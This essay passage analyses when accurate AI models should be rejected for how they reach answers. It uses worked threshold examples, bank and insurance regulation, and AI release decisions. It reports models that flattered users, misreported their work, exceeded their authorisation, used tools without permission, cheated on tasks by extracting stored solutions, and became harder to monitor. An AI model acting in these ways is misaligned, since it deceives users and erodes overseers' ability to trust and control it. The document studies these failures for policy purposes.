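Measuring *R* and *A* in accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the model is used to detect an illness, and missing a case does five times as much harm as a false alarm. The table keeps the accuracies from the example but splits the mistakes into missed cases and false alarms.

| Per 100 patients | Missed cases | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
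| Sound model | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Fallback | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Shortcut-driven model | 20 | 10 | 110 |

*R* is now 14 and *A* is 80, so the threshold falls from 27 to 15 per cent. The hospital should then reject a flagged model even if it passes the removal test, because the remaining probability of 17 per cent is above the threshold. But the hospital needs to know what kinds of mistakes the shortcut-driven model would make as well as how many, because if the 30 mistakes were 5 missed cases and 25 false alarms, *A* would be only 20 and the threshold would be 41 per cent.

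The threshold also depends on how long the failure lasts. If monitoring would reveal the broken cue after three months of the two-year period, and the hospital then went back to the fallback, *A* in the original example would shrink from 16 points to 2. The threshold would rise to 75 per cent, and the hospital should release the flagged model and monitor it. This works only if the correct answers become available soon enough to reveal the failure. Rejection can also be temporary. If a sound model could return after six months of further testing, *R* would be only 1.5 points, and the threshold without monitoring would be about 9 per cent.

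If a model uses a forbidden ground, *A* also includes a wrong that accuracy figures don't measure. If no gain in accuracy could outweigh that wrong, as some people may feel, then *A* is infinite and the threshold is zero. A lender would then have to reject every model, because no audit can clear one with complete certainty. When 6 points of accuracy are at stake, even a threshold of 1 per cent implies that the wrong is 99 times as bad as losing a sound model. People who reject models solely for the grounds they use can avoid putting a number on the wrong, but they still have to choose a standard of proof.

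### From flagged answers to a verdict on the model

Many audits flag individual answers rather than whole models. Suppose an auditor reads 200 of a model's right answers, and flags 61 per cent of those that relied on a shortcut and 17 per cent of those that didn't. A single flag would not justify rejecting the model, because even if it never used a shortcut, the auditor would have a 98 per cent chance of flagging at least one answer in any set of 20.

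The auditor should instead estimate the share of right answers that rest on a shortcut. If that share is *s*, the auditor can expect to flag 0.17 + 0.44*s* of the right answers, since a shortcut raises the chance of a flag from 17 to 61 per cent. If the auditor flags 50 of the 200 answers, or 25 per cent, the estimate of *s* is (0.25 − 0.17)/0.44, or 18 per cent.

Whether 18 per cent is too much depends on the fallback. The model gets 92 cases in 100 right and the fallback gets 86. If every answer that relied on the cue became wrong when the cue broke, the model would fall behind the fallback once more than 6 of its 92 right answers, about 7 per cent, relied on it. That assumption is pessimistic, because some of those answers might still be right. The threshold gives a definite meaning to the "material part" of a model's accuracy that makes it shortcut-driven.

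With 200 answers, chance alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 32 per cent, so the auditor hasn't quite shown that it exceeds 7 per cent. Reading 2,000 answers would narrow the range to between 14 and 22 per cent, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken false-alarm rate. With one answer in four flagged, a false-alarm rate of 12 per cent for this model would imply that 27 per cent of answers rest on a shortcut, while a rate of 22 per cent would imply only 8 per cent.

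If the hospital agrees to fail any model with more than 45 flags in 200 answers, a model without shortcuts would fail about 2 per cent of the time. A model whose accuracy would drop from 92 to 70 per cent without the cue, because 24 per cent of its right answers rely on it, would fail about 94 per cent of the time. Pooling the answers therefore turns a mediocre detector into a good one. But if the actual false-alarm rate were 22 per cent, perhaps because the model writes in an unfamiliar style, a model without shortcuts would fail about 40 per cent of the time.

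### What an audit has to establish before rejection

An auditor who recommends rejection has to show that the cue drives the model's outputs. A highlighted patch or an unmentioned hint is a reason to investigate, but an intervention that changes the outputs is much better evidence. The auditor also has to show that the cue is likely to stop being predictive in deployment, or that the model must not use it for this task. Otherwise *A* may be zero or negative, and even certainty about the shortcut would not justify rejection.

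The audit's error rates have to come from similar models and tasks, since a difference of a few points in the false-alarm rate can change the decision. Someone also has to measure the fallback's accuracy, preferably on the same cases as the model. If the hospital's existing system is right less than 70 per cent of the time, the model in the example is more accurate even after its cue breaks.

The hospital should set the bar before it sees the results, because an auditor who runs enough checks will find something odd in almost any model. If ten independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a sound model has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, propose that developers write down a "meta-rule", a set of criteria that can disqualify even a very accurate model, and justify each one. In their example, a loan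 model must be over 95 per cent accurate, use only information from the applicant's recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. (The true positive rate is the share of actual positive cases that a model identifies.)

Setting the standard before the audit also stops a developer from dismissing the check as unimportant after a bad result. But nobody can list every fault in advance, and the pneumonia researchers probably would not have listed a model treating asthma as protective. After an unexpected finding, the hospital can set a new standard for a follow-up test, if that test is safe.

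The developer should have a chance to answer, because it may know why a cue that looks odd is relevant to the task. An auditor may not realise, for example, that doctors order a cocaine test mainly for patients who worry them. The answer is useful only if developers can give it more often for sound models than for flawed ones. Suppose developers could produce evidence that the auditor can check for 60 per cent of the sound models that the audit flags, but for only 10 per cent of the shortcut-driven ones. If the developer produced such evidence, the probability that the flagged model is shortcut-driven would fall from 47 to 13 per cent. If it could not, the probability would rise to 67 per cent.

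Finally, rejection has to be better than repairing or restricting the model. Brown and colleagues found that a repair can leave overall performance almost unchanged. When they balanced the ages of patients with and without effusion in their training data, the networks' average AUC was 0.883, against 0.882 with the original data, and the networks' performance varied less with age. In networks that detect an enlarged heart, they found a shortcut based on race, but some retrained versions were fairer than the original and performed just as well. Repair can also be incomplete. With the deliberately biased data, penalising the networks for carrying information about age only halved the disparity.

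Restricting the model to some patients can be better than accepting or rejecting it outright. Suppose half of the hospital's patients come from clinics where the cue is sure to keep working. If the hospital uses the model for those patients and the 86 per cent fallback for the rest, overall accuracy will be 89 per cent whether or not the model is shortcut-driven. If the audit flags the model, that is three points better than rejecting it and about two points better than deploying it everywhere.

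### Who should decide how bad each mistake is

No experiment can determine how many false alarms are as bad as one missed illness. Philosophers discuss such judgements under the term inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't avoid making them. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug's toxic ingredient is below a lethal amount than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

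An auditor might try to avoid the problem by reporting only a probability and leaving the decision to the hospital. Rudner replies that reporting a probability of 47 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 47 per cent, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. This is correct but has limited force here, because an auditor can report a range, or show how the figure changes with the assumptions, and the hospital can then weigh the possible losses itself.

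Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, has a stronger argument, based on choices that scientists make before they calculate anything. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of cancer in rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, the seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some slides and decided by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

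A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will tend to understate the danger to the public, while treating them all as cancer will tend to impose needless costs on industry. A regulator who sees only the totals can't tell which policy the pathologist followed. Douglas uses this to argue, against the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, that scientists can't leave the consequences of error to the people who apply their work, because those people never see many of the choices that matter.

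Auditors also have to classify borderline cases. The table compares three policies in the worked example, with invented error rates for the strict and lenient ones.

| Treatment of borderline cases | Sensitivity (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Flagged models that are shortcut-driven (%) | Gain in accuracy, 86% fallback (points) | Gain in accuracy, 80% fallback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flag most | 80 | 35 | 36 | 0.9 | 0 |
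| Middle | 61 | 17 | 47 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Lenient: clear most | 40 | 5 | 67 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The hospital with the better fallback benefits from all three policies, and most from the middle one. The hospital with the worse fallback benefits only from the lenient policy, because flags from the other two don't reach its 55 per cent threshold. An auditor who picks one policy and reports only the verdict makes part of the decision for both hospitals. It would be better to mark findings as clear or borderline and give the error rates for each way of counting them.

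The hospital is better placed than the developer or the regulator to set the losses for each kind of mistake, provided it consults patients and publishes its figures before the audit. It faces the consequences of both rejecting a good model and releasing a harmful one. A developer loses money when a hospital rejects its model, but patients suffer most of the harm if the model fails. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the companies that profit from such models are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions. A regulator may be biased towards rejection, because people will blame it for a harmful model it allowed but may never hear of a good one it refused.

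### Equally accurate alternatives

Rejecting a model does the least harm when another model does the job equally well. In the worked example, the hospital should reject the model if the chance that it is shortcut-driven exceeds a threshold, which is the gap between 92 per cent and the fallback's accuracy, divided by 22. If a sound alternative is right 91 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 5 per cent. The hospital should then choose the alternative even if the original model has passed its audit, because a model that passes still has an 11 per cent chance of being shortcut-driven.

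Rudin argues that such alternatives are common when the data consist of meaningful recorded facts. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate, from more than 130 factors, whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, different methods performed within 1 per cent of each other on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data than by changing methods, and their most accurate models were simple ones.

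This is good evidence that a hospital or court should try a readable model before it accepts one nobody can follow. The evidence is weaker for images, where Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. It doesn't apply to a language model that drafts contracts, because that model has no readable substitute. A readable model can also make predictions on objectionable grounds. One of the three rules for predicting arrests treats young men differently from young women, although a defendant's lawyer could see this without commissioning an audit.

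Black and colleagues call it model multiplicity when equally accurate models differ in their predictions or internal workings. They expect it to increase as models become more complex, because small choices in training then affect more of the predictions. They cite two credit models, one that based its decisions on gender and another that based them on income and tax payments. The two made identical predictions on every case in the data, so replacing the first with the second would not have changed any of those decisions. Black and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit such a swap to give discriminatory decisions a respectable justification.

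*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a result by Paes and colleagues that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite. But there may still be no equally accurate model that avoids a particular cue. In the earlier lending example, a model without the phone records was right six percentage points less often. Even when such a model exists, finding it takes time and money. Trying different training settings is already standard practice, but collecting new kinds of data can be expensive. Black and colleagues suggest that developers record these limits on their search so that a regulator can judge whether they searched hard enough.

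An equally accurate alternative may also be shortcut-driven. Suppose it scores 91 per cent, would lose 22 points if its cue broke, and has the same 20 per cent chance of being shortcut-driven as the original model. Its expected accuracy is then 86.6 per cent, hardly better than the old system's 86. If it has passed the audit, its expected accuracy is 88.7 per cent. If people can read it and see that it uses no doubtful cue, the figure is 91 per cent. In these three cases, rejecting the original model is justified once its chance of being shortcut-driven exceeds 25, 15 and 5 per cent respectively. This is a strong argument for readable alternatives over opaque ones, because two opaque models trained on the same data may well share the same fault.

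Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that organisations using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have to search for less discriminatory versions and adopt them. In 2022, Black, Raghavan and Barocas found support for such a duty in the official commentary on American credit law, which covered practices that were discriminatory in effect. The CFPB has since removed the effects test from Regulation B, so that argument is now much weaker for ordinary consumer loans.

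Rudin considers forbidding black boxes (models that are secret or too complicated for people to follow) in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She acknowledges that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. A hospital would then know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the readable model, which it needs to calculate its threshold.

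## What developers and regulated industries have done

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off. The update had done well in tests, and the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

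### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed such updates. OpenAI ran benchmarks in mathematics, coding and conversation, and checked for dangerous answers. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with those for the old one. Experienced staff then talked to the model at length to catch problems the other checks might miss.

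The benchmarks and the A/B test looked good. The testers' complaint was vague and mostly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly identified the fault, sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of helping them), and OpenAI's release process did not test for it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. Flattery that earns a thumbs-up in training will earn one in the test too, just as the hospital's stamp predicted the diagnosis in both the training and the test X-rays. Flattery is a shortcut in the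 sense used here, since it wins approval without doing what the user needs. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, however, because OpenAI combined several changes in one update and calls its diagnosis an early assessment.

The testers judged the model's conversation, not how it produced its replies, so this was not a reasoning audit in the strict sense. The case still bears on the dispute because OpenAI had to decide whether a doubt it could not quantify should outweigh measured results. It now says that launching was the wrong call. But we know about these testers because they turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, and it has not said how often testers felt uneasy about them. If most of those updates made testers uneasy, their unease about this one would mean little.

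Even a weak warning can justify a short delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good update gives users one unit of benefit a day, a sycophantic one does ten units of harm a day, and the company needs four days to notice the harm and reverse it. Releasing a bad update does 40 units of harm. Delaying a sound update for a week to investigate it loses 7 units of benefit. If the investigation would reveal a fault, it is worthwhile when the probability of one is above 7/47, or 15 per cent. A month's delay would require a probability above 30/70, or 43 per cent. The testers' remarks could easily have justified a week spent finding out what bothered them, even if they did not justify cancelling the update.

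The calculation also depends on the harm being reversible. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday after the release and restored the previous version over the next day or so. It could not undo anything users had done in the meantime with the model's encouragement.

OpenAI had previously used its tests for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception mainly to track progress, and seldom to stop a release. It then promised to treat these faults, along with unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Testers still have no veto, because OpenAI weighs their impressions against the numbers. OpenAI also did not specify how strong an impression has to be, so it remains free to repeat its decision of April 2025.

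### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite choice. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used outside tools and services without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to the user.

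The finding concerned GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct. It does not show that the model got its right answers through shortcuts, and OpenAI did not give that as a reason for its decision. The decision is therefore a precedent for rejecting a capable model because of dishonest or unauthorised behaviour, which is only one sense of inappropriate reasoning. It does not support rejecting a model that answers honestly but relies on a copyright tag.

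Dishonest reports are a practical problem even for someone who cares only about outcomes. Suppose one model completes 95 of 100 tasks and reports the five it could not do, while another completes 97 but reports that it completed all 100. The first model's user can redo the five tasks and end up with none wrong, but the second model's user would have to check all 100 to find the three failures, which defeats the purpose of a model that works with little supervision. An accuracy score that counted only completed tasks would rank the second model higher.

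OpenAI also had reason to think that unauthorised actions could do serious harm. By then, according to Engadget, its agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) had broken into Australia's public health insurance system, a German coding forum and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engadget does not attribute these incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra. But they raised the plausible harm from releasing a model that oversteps its instructions, so a developer should hold a model back at a lower probability of that fault.

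Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI set the right threshold, because it has not published its tests in full and the press accounts give no scores. They cannot tell how much more often the new model misreported its work than the old one, or how reliably the tests distinguish a lie from a mistake. A model that wrongly reports a file as saved may have been trying to deceive the user or may have misread an error message. The user needs to know about the error in either case, but the two causes require different remedies.

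The rejection was temporary in effect. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problems, keep the same base model (the model before it is trained how to behave) and train it further with rewards for the right conduct. The company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #196*). If the tests had been wrong about GPT-6.1, rejecting it would have left users with its predecessor for about two months instead of a better model. In *AI #197*, thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many respects, though this is one user's impression.

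Retraining is also risky, because a model rewarded for good conduct in tests may learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when people are testing or training them. A retrained model therefore needs tests that differ from those used in retraining, so that it cannot pass simply by recognising them.

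### GPT-6 Astra, released with weaker monitoring

OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in early September 2026, although it reported that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. To monitor reasoning, a person or another program reads it for signs of misconduct. This is less useful when the model writes down less of its reasoning or writes it in a form readers cannot follow.

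The two decisions are compatible. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found bad behaviour, whereas the report on GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed only that one way of finding such behaviour had become less dependable. That makes a clean result less reassuring, but it does not make the model more likely to behave badly.

In the hospital example, a model that passed the audit had an 11 per cent chance of being unsound. If the audit caught only 30 per cent of unsound models instead of 61 per cent, with the same share of false alarms, that chance would be 17 per cent. The hospital that rejects models above 27 per cent would deploy the model in both cases. But the hospital whose threshold was 15 per cent, because missed illnesses did so much harm there, would deploy a model that passed the better audit and reject one that passed the worse audit.

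A decline in monitoring can be enough reason to refuse a model if an undetected fault would be very harmful and nothing else can detect it. OpenAI evidently judged that these conditions did not both hold for GPT-6 Astra, but it has not published a calculation that would let others check this judgment. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in the same month to work on safety and security, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

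### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In these cases, the developer had good results and a separate reason for doubt. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result itself was in doubt because it depended on how METR treated cheating. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

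The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person 20 hours. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on the other 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Successes | Attempts counted | Success rate (%) | Time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Discarded | 40 | 70 | 57 | 33 |
| Success | 70 | 100 | 70 | 80 |

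The last column assumes that the success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so a success rate of 40 per cent puts the horizon at half the length of the tested tasks, and a rate of 70 per cent puts it at four times their length. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

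A careful evaluator who judges models by outcomes alone would also refuse to count successes in which the model extracted a hidden solution, even though counting them gives the largest figure. A model can cheat this way only where somebody has already solved the problem and stored the answer within reach, and customers rarely pay for work that is already done. Such successes therefore don't predict useful outcomes.

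Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it could not cheat. That happened on some mathematics problems when Ren and colleagues discouraged shortcuts. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but assumes instead that the model cheats on a representative sample of tasks. If it cheats mostly on hard tasks, discarding them leaves an easier set and inflates the score.

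The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, which amounts to a removal test. Until someone does that, a buyer cannot reliably tell whether the model can do two days' work (16 working hours) unsupervised, because 16 hours falls between METR's lowest figure and the other two.

### Conceptual soundness in banking

Banks have had to examine the reasoning behind their models for much longer. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They asked banks to validate a model by comparing its forecasts with what later happened, monitoring it in use, and evaluating its "conceptual soundness", meaning the quality of its design, assumptions and choice of variables.

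A bank was supposed to do this last check even if the model had a good record. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to forbid the model's use or restrict it tightly until it had corrected them, and to reject the model if they were too severe to correct.

Mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis shows why a record of accurate forecasts may not be enough. While house prices rose, borrowers who fell behind on payments could usually sell the house or refinance the loan, so even risky loans had low losses. A model fitted to those years could forecast losses well until prices fell. Someone examining its assumptions could have noticed that it had no data on falling prices, just as the pneumonia researchers had no data on asthma patients treated at home.

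The guidance covered models that a bank bought as well as those it built. If a seller kept its code secret, the supervisors expected the bank to rely more on testing how the model's outputs responded to different inputs. Auditors now run similar tests on neural networks whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

The 2011 text is a better guide to how this practice began than to what banks must do today, because supervisors have been relaxing their demands. In October 2025, for example, the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year.

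Banks and their supervisors keep validation findings confidential, so it is hard to know how often banks have rejected accurate models as unsound. In a similar public case in 2014, the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's plan to pay more to its shareholders, although the bank would have stayed above the minimum capital levels in the Federal Reserve's simulated recession. It objected to the bank's methods, including its ability to project revenue and losses for important parts of its international business. Citigroup had to hold its payouts down, and its revised plan passed the following year.

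The objection covered a whole planning process, and forecasting models were only part of it. The good result was also a projection that no real recession had tested. But the case shows that a regulator can reject a satisfactory number because it does not trust how the bank produces such numbers. The consequences of the refusal were fairly mild, because the bank could keep paying shareholders what they already received. In 2019 the Federal Reserve stopped making this kind of objection for most large banks.

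### A rational link in insurance

American insurance regulators review each variable that affects a customer's price. State laws generally forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates, which roughly means charging different prices to people whose expected costs are the same. An insurer can usually defend a variable by showing that it predicts claims, and actuaries' professional standards do not require proof that it causes them.

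Some regulators want more than a correlation. *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, recommends that state reviewers ask for a "rational explanation" of a variable in an insurer's model. The explanation should give a plausible account of how the variable is connected with the risk of loss, in terms an educated layperson could understand. The insurer does not have to prove causation, but it should be able to show that the variable is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary.

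Credit history shows how hard that standard is to apply. In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission found that scores based on credit history predicted car insurance claims, but it could not establish why. People who are careful with money might also be careful drivers. People short of money might be more likely to claim for small losses that others would pay for themselves. Either explanation is plausible enough to count as rational, even if it is false. Requiring a plausible explanation may therefore exclude very few variables, because an insurer can usually think of one for a strong correlation.

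Most states allow car insurers to use credit history, but California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not. Critics object to the missing explanation, and they also say that credit history penalises people for being poor.

Regulators were firmer about price optimisation, in which an insurer uses a model to predict which customers will accept a higher price without shopping around. Such a model may be very accurate, but it predicts a customer's loyalty, which has no evident connection with the cost of insuring her. Maryland's regulator prohibited the practice in 2014, and California's followed in 2015, telling insurers that already used it to stop. This is the clearest example in either industry of regulators rejecting an accurate model because of the basis on which it set prices. They could do so without showing that its predictions would fail, because they objected to what it predicted, which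 they could learn from the insurer's own description.

The insurance precedent is easier to follow for models with a short list of declared variables than for neural networks. A reviewer can ask an insurer to justify using credit history because the filing lists it. If a neural network learns to rely on a cue during training, an audit has to reveal that cue before a reviewer can ask the developer to justify it.

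### Anthropic's delays and proposals in November 2026

AI developers have mostly made their own release decisions, with no supervisor able to overrule them. Some politicians want to change that. Engadget reports that when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was already asking a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight.

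On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for limiting the development of their most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong".

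Anthropic had already moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Scripps News reports that the company wanted at least six more weeks to improve safety and security, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not good enough. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the last two measures but treats the pause in releases and the six-week delay as the same thing.

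None of these delays followed a finding that a model reached right answers in the wrong way. The pause in releases was a response to weak safeguards around the models. The limit on internal use comes closer to a reasoning audit, since monitoring would examine what the model does, but Amodei said the reason for it was to strengthen the controls, not to address a particular fault.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block AI models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He proposes mandatory tests by public agencies or licensed outside organisations. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. A qualified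 agency would set those levels, and Amodei offers no figures for them.

Under this scheme, a regulator could refuse a model because of its reasoning if that reasoning was evidence of danger. For instance, an audit that found a model concealing its actions would be relevant to loss of control. Evidence that a medical model relied on hospital stamps probably would not be, although the model could still harm patients. The scheme covers frontier companies and the most serious risks, so medical regulators and hospitals would still make the decisions about that model.

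### OpenAI's limits and the question of monitorability

In a statement of 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers stop at successive levels of capability until they can demonstrate adequate safeguards. OpenAI thinks the test for passing the first level should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman also expects near-term progress to be limited by monitorability and alignment, which is whether a model behaves as people intend. OpenAI's statement calls for shared standards among developers but does not propose giving governments the power to block a release.

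Monitorability is the closest either company comes to naming the quality of reasoning as a criterion, but it is a different property. A model that openly writes that it chose an answer because a label in the file gave it away would pass a test of monitorability, even though it relied on a shortcut. A model that worked out the answer properly, but in steps nobody could read, would fail the test despite reasoning better.

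There is still a case for the criterion, because nobody can check whether a model reaches its answers properly without seeing how it reaches them. A developer who can't see this is in the same position as the pneumonia researchers, except that they had a readable model to fall back on. OpenAI has not claimed to have a readable model that could replace its best ones, so under its own proposal it might have to stop increasing capability until monitoring was adequate.

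The company wants to define those levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next small piece of text. Lower scores are better. On the logarithmic scale in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a limit they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to programs that monitor written reasoning.

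Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called base perplexity an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The measure, which he calls loss, describes a model after pretraining and does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for particular behaviour. OpenAI's new reward apparently made GPT-4o sycophantic during that later stage. OpenAI also planned to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, so a repaired version would have the same base perplexity as the version it shelved. Developers might therefore use perplexity to decide when to examine a model more closely, but they would need a different measure for the examination itself. Pachocki accepts that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining, and he proposes using it alongside other measurements.

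Critics doubt that such commitments would bind anyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can verify the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company's stock market filing of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. But outsiders cannot judge whether the work done in those weeks was sufficient.

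thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar complaint about audits. The main developers already test their models before release and let outside organisations test them too, but it is unclear what happens if a model fails. Both companies have promised independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and thezvi reports that the access has fallen short of that, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei's proposed law would supply a consequence by letting a regulator refuse the model. The regulator would still need to decide what counts as failing, and neither company has yet proposed a pass mark for how a model reasons.
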